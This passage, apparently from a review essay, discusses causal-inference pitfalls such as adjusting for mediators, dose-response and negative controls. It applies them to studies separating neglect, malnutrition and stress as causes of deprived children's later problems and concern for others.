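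Suppose the researcher now adjusts for IQ as well, hoping to find the direct effect of −4. Among well-fed children, the expected IQ is 90 for those who were deprived and 100 for those who were not, so a child with an IQ of 95 is 5 points above expectation in the first group and 5 points below it in the second. Only prenatal harm (U) and noise can explain these deviations. Prenatal harm contributes 9² = 81 to the variance of IQ around its expected value, and noise contributes 12² = 144, for a total of 225. The best estimate of U therefore falls by 9/225 = 0.04 for every point by which a child exceeds expectation. At an IQ of 95, U averages −0.2 for the deprived children and +0.2 for the others.

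The two groups had equal prenatal harm overall, but among children with the same IQ, the deprived children have had 0.4 standard deviations less of it. Each standard deviation of prenatal harm lowers V by 5 points, so this difference raises the deprived children's V by 2 points relative to the other children's and offsets half of the direct effect. The deprived children's average V is 50 − 4 − 1 + 1 = 46, and the other children's is 50 − 1 − 1 = 48. The difference of −2 is the same at every IQ.

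| Adjusted for | Difference in V | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −7.1 | Total effect plus the effect of extra underfeeding |
| N | −6 | Total effect of deprivation |
| N and IQ | −2 | Neither the total nor the direct effect |
| N, IQ and U | −4 | Direct effect, but U is unmeasured |

The other coefficients in the regression with N and IQ are wrong too. Each point of IQ appears to add 0.4 points to V, double its real effect, because a high IQ is also a sign of little prenatal harm. Underfeeding appears to raise V by 1.6 points, although it actually affects V only by lowering IQ. A strange result like this can be a sign that something is wrong with the adjustment.

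The error also distorts the conclusion about causes. The researcher would report that deprivation lowers V by 6 points in total and that 4 of those points operate through IQ, when only 2 do. Adjusting for IQ is not the cautious choice in this example, because it makes general developmental damage look twice as important as it is.

Groenwold, Palmer and Tilling (2021), in *To adjust or not to adjust?*, derive a formula for this bias in linear models. In the example, it multiplies the effects of deprivation on IQ (−10), prenatal harm on IQ (−9) and prenatal harm on V (−5), divides by 225 and reverses the sign, giving a bias of +2. If any of the three effects were zero, there would be no bias. If prenatal harm somehow raised V by 5 points while still lowering IQ, the bias would be −2 and the adjusted difference −6, which would exaggerate the direct effect.

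Even with no unmeasured cause like U, adjusting for a mediator gives a wrong figure for the total effect, and the error can go either way. Smit and colleagues simulated data in which education lowers the risk of breast cancer by reducing smoking but raises it by other routes. Better-educated women had a risk 2 percentage points higher before adjustment for smoking and 13 points higher after it, because the adjustment removed the protective route. Smit and colleagues' rule is that adjusting shrinks the estimate when the mediated route and the remaining routes work in the same direction, and exaggerates or reverses it when they work in opposite directions. Similarly, if neglect delayed a child's language and the child therefore told fewer convincing lies, adjusting scores on a callousness questionnaire for language could make neglect look worse than it was.

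The example assumes, for simplicity, that prenatal harm has no influence on who is deprived. In reality, parents may be more likely to give up a child with obvious problems. An IQ score taken years later would then reflect both the original problem and the effects of neglect. Groenwold and colleagues find that neither adjusting for such a score nor leaving it out is generally free of bias. In data on 132 schoolchildren, they estimated how much early literacy raised literacy two years later. The estimate was 0.70 when they adjusted for phonological skill measured in the first year, 0.74 when they left phonological skill out, and 0.63 when they adjusted for the same skill measured a year later. With 0.70 as the reference, adjusting for the later measurement produced more bias than not adjusting at all. In another example, on neuroticism and mortality, adjusting was the better choice under plausible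 assumptions. They suggest that researchers could present both results and calculate how large the bias in each might be.

### What mediation analysis assumes

Mediation analysis is the usual way to divide a total effect into a direct part and a part that operates through a mediator. Following *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, the natural direct effect of deprivation would be the change in V if a child were deprived but kept the IQ they would have had without deprivation. The controlled direct effect would be the change in V due to deprivation if everyone's IQ were fixed at the same value. Both equal −4 in the worked example because each point of IQ changes V by the same amount in deprived children as in others. The two effects can differ when that amount depends on deprivation.

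Nobody can observe a neglected child with the IQ of their unneglected self, so the method needs assumptions. *Sampling weighting strategies in causal mediation analysis* lists four about confounding:

1. No unmeasured factor confounds the effect of the exposure on the mediator.
2. No unmeasured factor confounds the effect of the exposure on the outcome.
3. No unmeasured factor confounds the effect of the mediator on the outcome.
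4. No factor that confounds the effect of the mediator on the outcome, measured or not, is itself a result of the exposure.

Random assignment deals with only the first two. A trial of foster care randomizes which children go to families, but not their IQ five years later. As *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* explains, a person's score on the mediator results from how they responded to the treatment. Children whose IQ rises a lot in foster care may have been healthier at birth or may have had more devoted foster parents, and either could also make the children more caring. In the worked example, U is unrelated to deprivation, as it would be on average after random assignment, and the adjusted estimate is still wrong by half.

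The fourth assumption is particularly hard to satisfy in studies of deprived children. Moving to a family may reduce a child's chronic stress, which may in turn improve both IQ and behaviour towards others. If researchers ignore stress, it confounds the relation between IQ and behaviour. If they adjust for it in an ordinary regression, they remove from the estimate any benefit of the family that comes through lower stress. A mediation analysis of the boys in the Bucharest trial also depends on the third and fourth assumptions, even though the trial was randomized.

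Researchers can sometimes randomize the mediator separately, for example by giving some children intensive teaching and seeing whether their concern for others changes. When they can't, *Enhancing causal inference in population-based neuroimaging data in children and adolescents* recommends calculating how strong an unmeasured confounder would need to be to reduce the estimated effects to zero. In the worked example, a researcher who found a direct effect of −2 might suppose that a hidden factor lowers IQ by 9 points per standard deviation. For the true direct effect to be zero, that factor would also have to raise the values score by 5 points. It is hard to believe that a prenatal harm would damage cognition and also make children markedly kinder. The researcher could therefore reasonably conclude that deprivation had some effect apart from IQ, but would not know that the true figure was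 −4.

### Dose-response

In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed considerations for judging whether an association is causal. One was dose-response, meaning that more of the exposure goes with more of the outcome. He thought the case against smoking was much stronger because deaths from lung cancer rose with the number of cigarettes smoked daily. Studies of deprived children have found similar gradients. The Bucharest paper on attachment disorder cites a linear relationship between how long children adopted from Romania had been deprived and their signs of disinhibited attachment disorder up to age six.

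Shimonovich and colleagues argue that researchers give dose-response too much weight, because a confounder can easily produce it. For example, age at adoption may depend on which children adoptive parents chose. Suppose that deprivation has no effect, that every child is well fed, and that parents choose the healthiest babies first. If prenatal harm has the same effects as in the worked example, each standard deviation of U lowers V by 6.8 points, 5 directly and 1.8 through IQ. If U averages −0.5 among children adopted in their first year, 0 in the second and +0.5 in the third, their values scores will average 53.4, 50 and 46.6. The scores fall steadily with time in the institution, even though that time has no effect on them.

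This kind of selection does happen. The Bucharest paper cites an earlier study in which redheaded children, and children whose mothers had mental health problems, typically remained in the institution. Red hair presumably doesn't affect whether a child cares about others, so a longer stay for that reason would be almost as good as a random one. A mother's mental health problems could affect the child through genes or pregnancy, so they would be a confounder. Selection may matter less than usual among the Romanian adoptees, because British families adopted them only after the revolution, so their age at leaving depended partly on how old they were in 1989, which adoptive parents did not choose.

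The lack of a gradient can also mislead. Some exposures cause harm once they reach a threshold, and further exposure makes little difference. If a few months of severe neglect were enough to cause the damage, a study of children who had all spent at least a year in institutions might find no relation between the damage and length of stay. The weak associations between time in care and callous-unemotional traits are therefore some evidence against a cumulative effect, but much weaker evidence against early deprivation having any effect.

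### Specificity

Bradford Hill also gave some weight to specificity, where an exposure is associated with one outcome and not with others. Specificity could help with the question of values. If deprived children showed little concern for others but had normal growth, IQ and attention, general developmental damage would be an unlikely cause.

Children from the worst institutions lag in almost everything, but this does not show that general damage explains their lack of concern. A severe shortage of social input could affect language, attention and values by separate routes. In the worked example, deprivation lowers both IQ and V, yet two-thirds of its effect on V is direct. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* notes that the epidemiologists Kenneth Rothman and Sander Greenland called the demand for specificity "useless and misleading", because a cause such as smoking can have many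 effects.

A specific result would be more informative, but it could still be misleading. A crude cognitive test might miss a delay that affects behaviour, so that only the behaviour appears abnormal. A genetic or prenatal problem might also affect social behaviour more than IQ, and the damage would then be specific but have no social cause.

### Negative-control outcomes

Shimonovich and colleagues consider negative controls a more useful development of the same idea. A negative-control outcome is one that the exposure cannot cause but that the suspected confounder can. In their example about alcohol and tuberculosis, the negative-control outcome is head lice, which overcrowding can cause but drinking cannot. If drinkers still have more lice after researchers adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment has probably failed, and the tuberculosis result is suspect.

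*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for using a negative control outcome to detect confounding. The exposure must not cause it, directly or indirectly, and it must share the confounders of the outcome under study. *Pathways through which water, sanitation, hygiene, and nutrition interventions reduce antibiotic use* used bruises that caregivers had noticed in the past week as a negative control in a trial with young children. Bruises would fail the first condition in a study of institutions, because staff or other children may hit a child.

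Birth weight is a better candidate for adjustment, since nothing that happens in an institution can change it. In the Bucharest study, the institutional children had been lighter at birth than the family-reared group, but the two randomized groups had similar birth weights.

Neither result settles whether confounding affected the children's values. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that a spurious association with the control may come from another bias, such as measurement error, and that its size may say little about the bias in the main result. Whatever made the children lighter may have had no influence on their concern for others. A reassuring result can also be wrong if the sample is small, two biases cancel out, or the control misses an important confounder, such as a heritable tendency to callousness that might not affect birth weight. Bots and colleagues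 cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3 per cent explained why the control should share the biases of the main analysis.

The check is most useful when researchers repeat the main analysis exactly, including its adjustments. Suppose that in the worked example each standard deviation of prenatal harm also lowered birth weight by 200 grams. Without adjustment, deprived children and other children would have the same average birth weight, so the comparison would pass the check. After adjustment for underfeeding and IQ, the deprived children would appear to have been 80 grams heavier at birth. Deprivation after birth cannot have made them heavier, so the researcher would know that the adjustment had created the difference.

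## Separating underfeeding from missing care

Many of the Romanian adoptees had been underfed as well as neglected, so hunger could explain much of their later problems. Researchers could separate the effects of underfeeding and neglect only because some children arrived in Britain at a normal weight after a long stay in an institution, while others were badly underweight after a short one.

### Splitting the Romanian adoptees by weight

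In a 2008 analysis, the ERA researchers sorted the adoptees by weight and by length of deprivation. They counted children as subnourished if their weight on arrival was at least 1.5 standard deviations below the British norm. About 7 per cent of ordinary British children are that light.

Children of normal weight who had a long stay and underweight children who had a short one are especially informative in this comparison. If hunger did the damage, the first group should have developed well and the second should have had problems. If neglect did the damage, the first group should have had problems and the second should have developed well.

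The results mostly pointed to neglect. Low weight had a substantial effect only on IQ, whereas longer deprivation predicted worse results on every outcome measured up to age 11. *Deprivation-specific psychological patterns* (Rutter, Sonuga-Barke and colleagues, 2010) lists the problems that the early assessments had linked most strongly to the institutions: cognitive impairment, inattention and overactivity, disinhibited attachment, and behaviour resembling autism. Hunger is therefore a poor explanation for most of these problems.

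However, none of those problems is a value-relevant outcome, and the ERA researchers had not yet measured callous-unemotional traits when the children were 11. The analysis makes it less likely that hunger caused the children's social difficulties in general, but it supports conclusions about their concern for others only by analogy.

The researchers also measured head circumference, a rough guide to brain size. Children who had spent more than six months in an institution had much smaller heads than normal, even when their weight was normal. This suggests that underfeeding wasn't the only way the institutions harmed children's brains. It doesn't rule out general developmental damage, though, because neglect may also have slowed brain growth, and a child with a stunted brain may have trouble with many things besides caring about people.

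It is less clear whether the smaller heads explain the children's later problems. In the 2008 analysis, head size did not account for the effects of deprivation, but Rutter and colleagues, with data up to age 15, found that it played a significant indirect part. For *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, Mackes, Golm and colleagues (2020) scanned 67 of the Romanian adoptees and 21 of the British ones as young adults. The Romanian group's brains were 8.6 per cent smaller on average, and each additional month of deprivation was associated with a further reduction of about 3 cubic centimetres. Brain volume statistically accounted for about half of the 11-point difference in IQ between the groups and a third of the difference in ADHD symptoms. These figures depend on the usual assumptions of mediation analysis, but they make it harder to argue that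 brain growth was irrelevant.

Adjusting for weight on arrival did not change the relation between deprivation and brain volume, so Mackes and colleagues conclude that underfeeding is unlikely to explain it. But children who were heavier on arrival tended to have larger brains as adults. This association narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so underfeeding may well have had a smaller effect of its own.

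The main weakness of all these analyses is that nobody recorded what the children ate. A child can get enough calories to reach a normal weight and still be short of iron, zinc or vitamins. Suppose that iron deficiency lowers a behaviour score by 5 points, and that among children of normal weight, 10 per cent of those who left the institutions early and 50 per cent of those who left late were deficient. The late leavers would then score 2 points lower on average because of their diet, and researchers who relied on weight to judge nutrition would attribute those 2 points to neglect.

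Length of deprivation is an equally indirect measure of neglect. The researchers knew how many months each child had spent in an institution, but not how often anyone had picked the child up or talked to them. A longer stay also meant more infections, more chances to be frightened or hurt, and more months on a poor diet. The ERA result is therefore best read as showing that most of the harm came from something about the institutions other than a shortage of calories.

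### Growth failure without a shortage of food

Weight is also a flawed measure of food because neglect can stop children from growing even when they have enough to eat. The British nutritionist Elsie Widdowson discovered this by accident in Germany after the Second World War. *Emotional Deprivation in Children* (Rogol, 2020) describes her study of two orphanages where the children were short and thin. Both orphanages received the same meagre rations for six months. For the next six months, one received extra bread, jam and orange juice.

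Just as one orphanage began to receive extra food, a harsh housemother moved there from the other. She reprimanded the children in public, particularly at meals, and they lived in fear of her. The children with the extra food then grew more slowly than the children she had left behind. She had been allowed to bring eight favourites with her, and she was kind to them. They ate the same food as the other children in the house but grew slightly faster than before.

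This was not a proper experiment. There were only two houses, the housemother chose her own favourites, and frightened children may have eaten less. Still, it shows that providing food is not enough to make children grow, and a researcher who recorded only their size would have drawn the wrong conclusion about their rations.

Later work suggested a mechanism. When a child is starving, the pituitary gland releases plenty of growth hormone, but the body stops responding to it, which saves energy. Some neglected children instead release too little growth hormone, and they are very short but have a normal weight for their height. When they move somewhere kinder, their hormone levels recover and they grow fast without treatment. Rogol argues that the hormones recover much too quickly for better nutrition alone to be responsible. Doctors call the condition psychosocial short stature and confirm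 the diagnosis if the child starts growing again after leaving home.

It mainly affects children over two or three. In younger children, growth failure in a neglectful home usually does come from a lack of food. In one study that Rogol describes, 16 infants who were failing to grow gained weight in hospital whether they received a little mothering or a lot, provided they got enough calories. They went on gaining weight at home while a member of the research team made sure they were fed. Some of their mothers admitted withholding food.

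Low weight could therefore mean different things for different ERA children. In a baby it probably indicated hunger, though neglect may have caused the hunger. A three-year-old might have been light for their age only because they were short, and short because nobody had looked after them. Where neglect caused the low weight, adjusting for weight would remove part of the effect of neglect, an error called over-adjustment. The underweight group would also have been more neglected, as well as hungrier, than the other children. That should have made low weight look more harmful than hunger was, yet low weight still had little effect on anything but IQ.

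The Bucharest trial provides randomized evidence that a child's surroundings affect growth. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Caregiving Disruptions Affect Growth and Pubertal Development in Early Adolescence*, measured the children repeatedly up to age 12. By then the foster-care group was on average 3.5 centimetres taller and 4.5 kilograms heavier than the group assigned to care as usual. The benefit of family life may be greater than these differences suggest, because many children in the usual-care group also left the institutions during those years and the researchers still analysed them as part of that group.

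Foster parents probably fed the children differently too, so the trial cannot show that affection made them taller. But diet is less likely to be the whole explanation, because within the foster-care group, children who changed caregivers more often after the age of two and a half grew more slowly. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the stress of adapting to new homes. However, nobody assigned those changes at random, and a sickly or difficult child may both grow slowly and be harder for a family to keep.

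Foster care did not make the children's heads grow faster. It may have started too late to do so, because heads grow most in the first year of life and the children were two years old on average when they joined their foster families. But their attachment problems improved, so at least some of the social harm that institutions do must be reversible without catch-up in head size. This is evidence against treating every social difficulty in these children as a symptom of a stunted brain.

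### Malnourished children who lived with their families

The ERA results suggest that hunger was not the main cause of the adoptees' difficulties, but they do not rule out that hunger harms social behaviour. To find out whether it does, researchers have to study malnourished children who were not in institutions.

A team led by the psychiatrist Janina Galler has followed such a group in Barbados since infancy. Bower's *Early malnutrition bodes ill for adult personality* describes a comparison, at about age 40, of 77 people who had been hospitalised for malnutrition at around seven months with 57 people of the same age who had always had enough to eat. All had been born at a normal weight. After their malnutrition, the first group received food assistance, home visits and health checks through a government programme until they were 12, so their severe hunger was mostly limited to the first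 year.

As adults they described themselves as more anxious, hostile and mistrustful, and less warm and cooperative, than the comparison group did. About a third scored high on a broad measure of emotional distress, compared with 7 per cent of the comparison group. The differences remained when the researchers excluded people with low IQs, so severe cognitive damage does not explain them.

The details of the personality test don't clearly show that early hunger alone can make people care less about others. Psychologists commonly divide personality into five broad traits, of which agreeableness is the closest to concern for others. According to a 2026 review, *The putative role of the microbiota in the development of neuropsychiatric disorders*, the malnourished group differed in the other four traits, being more neurotic and less extraverted, open and conscientious. Mistrust and uncooperativeness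 are aspects of low agreeableness, so that trait may have been somewhat affected too, but people can be suspicious and unhappy without being callous.

Family conditions are also a serious confounder. A baby who reaches hospital starving at seven months has probably come from a household in difficulty, and Bower mentions that many of the mothers reported symptoms of depression, which can make it harder to look after a child. The Barbados researchers have tried to adjust for this, with mixed results. *Low Blood Zinc, Iron, and Other Sociodemographic Factors Associated with Behavior Problems* reports that the malnourished group's higher aggression in adolescence persisted after adjustment for living standards and the mother's depression. But Hock and colleagues also studied schizotypal personality, a pattern of odd thinking and discomfort with other people, in the same group in their forties.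 *Nutrition, Sleep, and Exercise as Healthy Behaviors in Schizotypy* reports that its link with malnutrition was no longer significant after adjustment for childhood maltreatment and living standards. Some of the apparent effect of hunger may therefore be an effect of how families treated their children.

A much larger study, *Malnutrition at Age 3 Years and Externalizing Behavior Problems* (Liu, Raine and colleagues, 2004), examined aggression and delinquency in 1,795 children born in two towns in Mauritius. When the children were three, paediatricians checked most of them for four signs of malnutrition: cracks at the corners of the mouth, reddish hair, thin hair and anaemia. Nearly a quarter had at least one. Teachers or parents rated the children's behaviour at 8, 11 and 17.

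The study's results varied by age, although people often cite it as showing that malnutrition leads to aggression and delinquency at 8, 11 and 17. At 8 the malnourished children were more aggressive and hyperactive than the other children. At 11 they were more hyperactive, but no more aggressive or delinquent. At 17 they had higher scores for conduct disorder and restlessness, but not for delinquency with friends. Children with more signs of malnutrition tended to behave worse at 8 and 17, but very few had three signs (only four of those assessed at 17), so this gradient is not strong evidence.

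The differences persisted after adjustment for family adversity. The researchers measured adversity when the children were three by counting problems such as uneducated parents, a crowded home, a teenage mother or a separation from the parents. This index captures poverty fairly well but is a poor measure of whether anyone played with or comforted the child. If parents who neglected their children also fed them badly, much of the confounding would remain.

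Adjusting for cognitive ability removed the association between malnutrition and bad behaviour at 8 and 11, but not the overall difference between the groups at 17. Liu, Raine and colleagues take this to mean that malnutrition lowers IQ, which then leads to bad behaviour. That is plausible, but they adjusted the age 8 ratings using an ability test from the same age as the malnutrition check, so they cannot be sure whether malnutrition or low ability came first. If they are right, malnutrition affected the children's conduct mainly by damaging their cognitive ability, which is a reason to be wary of reading the conduct as a sign of their values.

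In a letter, *Behavioral Effects of Childhood Malnutrition*, Galler and colleagues on the Barbados team objected that the Mauritius researchers had checked nutrition only once and had ignored height and weight. They added that in an earlier paper on the same children, the taller and heavier three-year-olds had turned out to be more aggressive. Liu answered in *Dr. Liu and Colleagues Reply* that a shortage of iron or zinc is a different kind of malnutrition from a shortage of calories, that height depends heavily on genes, and that big children may learn that aggression works. The reply is reasonable, and it applies equally to the ERA study, which would have classified an anaemic child of normal weight as adequately nourished.

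The effects of food shortage and family trouble can be hard to separate even when researchers measure both. In *Measuring and understanding social-emotional behaviors in preschoolers from rural Pakistan*, children whose households were short of food when the children were two behaved worse at four, and adjusting for the children's height did not weaken the association. This may be because parents who worry about food have less patience with their children, in which case a food shortage would affect behaviour even in children who were not malnourished.

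Other evidence is less vulnerable to this problem because something outside the family determined who was short of nutrients. Liu, Raine and colleagues cite a study of a wartime famine by Neugebauer, Hoek and Susser, which found that men whose mothers had gone hungry during pregnancy had two and a half times the normal rate of antisocial personality disorder. That diagnosis involves a persistent disregard for other people's rights, so it is closer to values than hyperactivity is. The effect appeared only if the hunger came in the first six months of pregnancy, before the child could have missed any care. But the mothers had lived through a war as well as a famine, and the result concerns damage done before birth, which no institution could have caused.

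A British trial went further by randomly assigning adult prisoners to receive either a placebo or a supplement of vitamins, minerals and fatty acids. Those who received the supplement behaved less violently and antisocially in prison. Researchers in the Netherlands later replicated the finding with young prisoners. Nobody changed how the prisoners were treated, so nutrition must be able to affect conduct without any change in social input. The supplements probably didn't give the men new values and may just have made them less irritable, which is why conduct is an unreliable guide to what people care about.

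### Giving food and play separately

A trial can do the same for young children by giving some of them extra food at random. In the late 1960s, researchers in Guatemala paired four poor villages by size. At random, one village in each pair received a drink with protein, and the other received a drink with the same vitamins and minerals but no protein and about a third of the calories. In *Influence of enhanced nutrition and psychosocial stimulation in early childhood*, Ramírez-Luzuriaga, DiGirolamo and colleagues (2021) followed the children to ages 40 to 57. The protein drink was positively but inconsistently associated with mental control, a sense of purpose and confidence in coping with problems. Stimulation at home, such as toys, books and being taught to count, was more strongly associated with these outcomes.

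That comparison is biased against food, or possibly against stimulation. Researchers assigned the better drink to villages at random, but parents decided how much to stimulate their children, and parents who teach their children a lot may differ in many other ways. With only four villages, even the food comparison could reflect some other difference between them. Having a sense of purpose also doesn't show that someone cares about other people.

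Some trials have combined food with other help. One programme in Mauritius gave children aged three to five better nutrition alongside other kinds of enrichment. Liu reports that it reduced conduct disorder at 17 and crime at 23, with a greater benefit for conduct disorder among children who had shown signs of malnutrition. The food might explain that greater benefit, or the malnourished children might also have been the most neglected and gained most from the attention. The results fit both explanations because every child in the programme received both the food and the other enrichment.

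A factorial trial avoids this by giving each ingredient with and without the other. The best example began in Kingston, Jamaica, in 1987. *Cognitive, psychosocial, and behaviour gains at age 31 years* (Walker, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers surveyed poor neighbourhoods and enrolled 129 children aged 9 to 24 months who were stunted, meaning more than two standard deviations below the normal height for their age. The researchers assigned the children to four groups for two years, and 127 finished.

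| | No play sessions | Weekly play sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **No extra food** | 33 children | 30 children |
| **Extra food** | 32 children | 32 children |

The extra food was a kilogram of milk-based formula each week. In the play sessions, a community health worker brought simple toys and picture books to the home, played with the child and mother together, and encouraged the mother to talk to, respond to and praise the child. Health workers also visited the other two groups every week, and all the children had free health care. The visits alone are therefore unlikely to explain any difference between the children who had play sessions and those who did not.

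The effect of play is the average of two comparisons: play alone against neither, and both against food alone. Within each comparison the children receive the same food, so food cannot explain the result. The effect of food works the same way. Suppose that average scores on some test were 70 with neither, 72 with food, 76 with play and 78 with both. Play would then add 6 points and food 2, whether or not the child had the other. If the scores were instead 70, 70, 70 and 78, each would add 4 points on average, but that average would be misleading because neither does anything alone. The design can reveal such an interaction, which is the difference between the two comparisons. But the estimate of the interaction has twice the margin of error of the estimate for play or food. With about 30 children in each group, the trial could have detected only a very large interaction.

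Children who had the play sessions were well ahead in development when the trial ended. The difference was not significant at age 7, but it was clear again at 11 and every later assessment. At 22, those who had had the play sessions had higher IQs, more education, better mental health and higher incomes, and they were less violent.

When the participants were 31, the researchers tested 95 of them and compared those who had received play sessions, whether or not they had also received food, with those who had not. The play group's average IQ was 78, against 72 for the others, an effect of 0.57 standard deviations. The play group was also less depressed and more conscientious, and drank less alcohol. The mothers' education does not explain these benefits, since only 8 per cent of mothers in the play group had passed secondary school exams, compared with 23 per cent in the other group.

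The effect on agreeableness, the result that bears most directly on values, was only 0.07 standard deviations. This doesn't support the idea that early stimulation makes people more considerate, but it doesn't refute it either. The questionnaire covered all five personality traits with just ten items, and the margin of error allows for a benefit of nearly half a standard deviation. The trial also added play and conversation to the lives of Jamaican children who had lived with their families throughout, so it cannot show what happens to children who have no caregiver.

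The effect on violence seen at 22 did not reappear at 31. The stimulated group reported somewhat fewer fights, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, and the result for guns and gangs slightly favored the unstimulated group. Walker and colleagues suggest that people in this population may be more prone to violence at 22 than at 31, so there would be less violence for the play sessions to prevent at the later age. Chance could also partly explain the result at 22, since the sample was small.

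The trial included a separate group of children from the same neighbourhoods who had not been stunted. At 31 they had higher IQs than both stunted groups but were also more violent. They were not part of the randomization, and the stunted children's families tended to be poorer, so the comparison is weak evidence about causes. It still shows that poor growth is not always accompanied by more violence. The tall, aggressive three-year-olds in Mauritius are a similar case.

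In the factorial design, play and conversation improved underfed children's cognition even without extra food, so a lack of stimulation must have caused part of their delay. This casts some doubt on studies that attribute all of malnourished children's low IQ to diet. The result doesn't show that food is unimportant, because a weekly bag of formula may have been too little or too late for children who were already stunted, and the analysis at age 31 did not report a separate effect for the formula.

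The trial cannot show why the stimulated participants were less violent at 22. The play sessions encouraged mothers to be responsive, but they also taught language, concentration and problem-solving. Someone with a higher IQ, more schooling and a better income has more to lose from a fight and more ways to avoid one, even if they care no more about the other person. Someone who is less depressed may also be less easily provoked. Randomizing food and play separately cannot distinguish these explanations, because the play sessions could have improved thinking, mood and concern for others together.

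## Separating stress and threat from missing care

A child who has enough to eat may still be frightened much of the time. In an institution, the cause might be a harsh member of staff, an older bully, a painful illness, or crying that nobody answers. This chronic stress could leave a child hostile or emotionally numb even if the child had every chance to learn to care for other people.

The body's main hormonal response to stress begins in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. The hypothalamus signals the pituitary gland, which signals the adrenal glands above the kidneys to release cortisol. Rising cortisol then acts on the brain to end the response. The sympathetic nervous system works faster, raising the heart rate within seconds. After repeated stress, either system may react too strongly or too weakly. Wade and colleagues cite some evidence that strong reactions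 are linked more to anxiety and depression, and weak ones to aggression and defiance.

A child who has learned to watch for danger may mistake an accidental shove for an attack and hit back. Another child, unable to escape distress, may stop feeling much at all, including when someone else is hurt.

### Calming as part of care

A young baby can do very little about its own distress. A caregiver normally notices signs of hunger or discomfort, often before the baby is really upset, and then holds it, feeds it or removes whatever is bothering it (Sheridan, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2018, *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*). Babies in institutions get much less of this care. *Environmental and neurodevelopmental contributors to youth mental illness* describes the hypothesis that the brain circuits that handle emotion mature early when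 parental care is missing or unreliable, because the child has to calm itself. Early maturation may help at first but leave the child worse at managing emotion later.

If calming is part of what a caregiver supplies, stress is one way missing care does harm, not a separate cause. Some researchers define stress to include missing care. *Early Life Stress and Adversity in Children*, for example, counts neglect as a form of early-life stress. Adjusting for cortisol would then remove part of the effect of missing care, just as adjusting for IQ can. But beatings also cause stress, and that stress would be a confounder in a study of missing care. A cortisol sample cannot show whether a child was beaten or went without care.

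Whether missing care harms children through stress still matters to the claim about values. If comfort from an adult matters only because it keeps the stress system working properly, anything else that kept children calm might do just as well. The claim that children learn to care from people who care for them therefore requires evidence that the adult gives the child something that calm alone would not.

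### Deprivation and threat as dimensions

McLaughlin, Sheridan and Lambert proposed a way to separate deprivation from threat in *Childhood adversity and neural development* (2014). They defined deprivation as the absence of inputs that a developing child would normally receive, and threat as experiences that endanger the child's physical integrity. Both vary in degree, and a child can experience high levels of both.

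McLaughlin, Sheridan and colleagues (2021), in *The Value of Dimensional Models of Early Experience*, contrast the dimensional model with two older approaches. Researchers who study one adversity at a time may attribute to it the effects of another that came with it. Researchers who count adversities treat a beating and a lack of affection as interchangeable. The dimensional model predicts that deprivation will mainly affect cognitive development, such as language and self-control, while threat will mainly affect how a child detects and reacts to danger. It also predicts that either can disrupt the stress system.

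The reasoning comes from research on how experience shapes the brain. If experimenters close one of a kitten's eyes early in life, its visual cortex develops abnormally because it lacks input from that eye, whether or not the kitten is distressed. McLaughlin and colleagues argue that a lack of language could likewise impair a child who never found that lack stressful. If concern for others worked in the same way, missing care could weaken it without any stress. But this is an extrapolation, because McLaughlin and colleagues' predictions do not cover concern for others, and they say that much less is known about complex thinking than about sight and language.

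To test the model, researchers measure threat and deprivation in the same children and put both into one analysis, so that the estimate for threat compares children with equal deprivation. McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies in which children from threatening homes were unusually good at recognising angry faces, but deprived children were not. *Early Adversity Imprints Multisystem Biological Aging* notes that a meta-analysis found early puberty and faster ageing of cells after threat but not after deprivation. *Testing Deprivation and Threat* (Carozza, Holmes and Astle, 2022), a preregistered analysis of a large British cohort, also found two separate dimensions. However, deprivation was linked to later emotional functioning as well as cognition, so its effects were less clearly separated from those of threat than the model suggests.

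### Whether the two come apart in real lives

The psychologist Seth Pollak, one of the model's main critics, helped to start this line of research. In 2000 he reported that physically abused children processed emotion differently from neglected ones. In *Rethinking Concepts and Categories for Understanding the Neurodevelopmental Effects of Childhood Adversity*, Smith and Pollak (2021) consider that approach a mistake.

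Smith and Pollak first object that the categories of deprivation and threat are vague. A toddler left alone lacks care but is also in danger, a hungry child may fear for their life, and a violent parent provides little comfort. They also report that more than 95 per cent of maltreated children suffer several types of maltreatment. If a combination has its own effect, it makes no sense to adjust for one part to find the effect of the other. They describe an experiment in which rat mothers had too little material to build a nest. The mothers spent less time nursing their pups, stepped on them and handled them roughly, so a single shortage produced both deprivation and threat.

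Smith and Pollak's third objection is that they find no consistent biological signature for either kind of adversity. In animals and in people, both kinds alter the hippocampus, the amygdala and the control of cortisol.

McLaughlin and colleagues reply that they never proposed sorting children into separate categories, and that their model always treated changes in the stress system as a shared effect. They add that correlations between adversities in the general population are small to moderate, well below the level of about 0.8 at which statisticians start to worry. The arithmetic supports this second point. When two predictors correlate at 0.4, the margin of error for each one's estimated effect is only about 9 per cent wider than if they were unrelated, compared with 67 per cent wider at 0.8.

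A large sample can make up for that loss of precision, but not for a bad measure. If a neglect questionnaire partly measures how frightened a child was, an effect of fear will look like an effect of deprivation, however many children take part. In studies of institutions, nearly all the children were severely deprived, and researchers seldom know how often staff or other children hurt them, so there may be no usable measure of threat.

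### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The model links fear learning to threat, so studies of fear learning should favour it. In *Reduced discrimination between signals of danger and safety but not overgeneralization*, Klingelhöfer-Jens, Hutterer and colleagues (2025) showed 1,402 healthy adults two faces, one of which was sometimes paired with a scream, and measured their reactions by how much their skin sweated. Adults who reported childhood maltreatment distinguished less between the faces, mainly because they reacted less to the face paired with the scream. The researchers then analysed the data as different theories recommend, by counting adversities, by testing abuse and neglect separately, and by adjusting each for the other, but no approach was clearly better.

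Their sample also suggests that the overlap between types of maltreatment depends on how one counts it. Of 203 people who reported at least moderate maltreatment, 55 reported both abuse and neglect. Smith and Pollak's figure is far higher, partly because it would count two forms of neglect in one child as overlap. But the participants were all healthy adults, among whom the worst combinations of abuse and neglect may be rarer.

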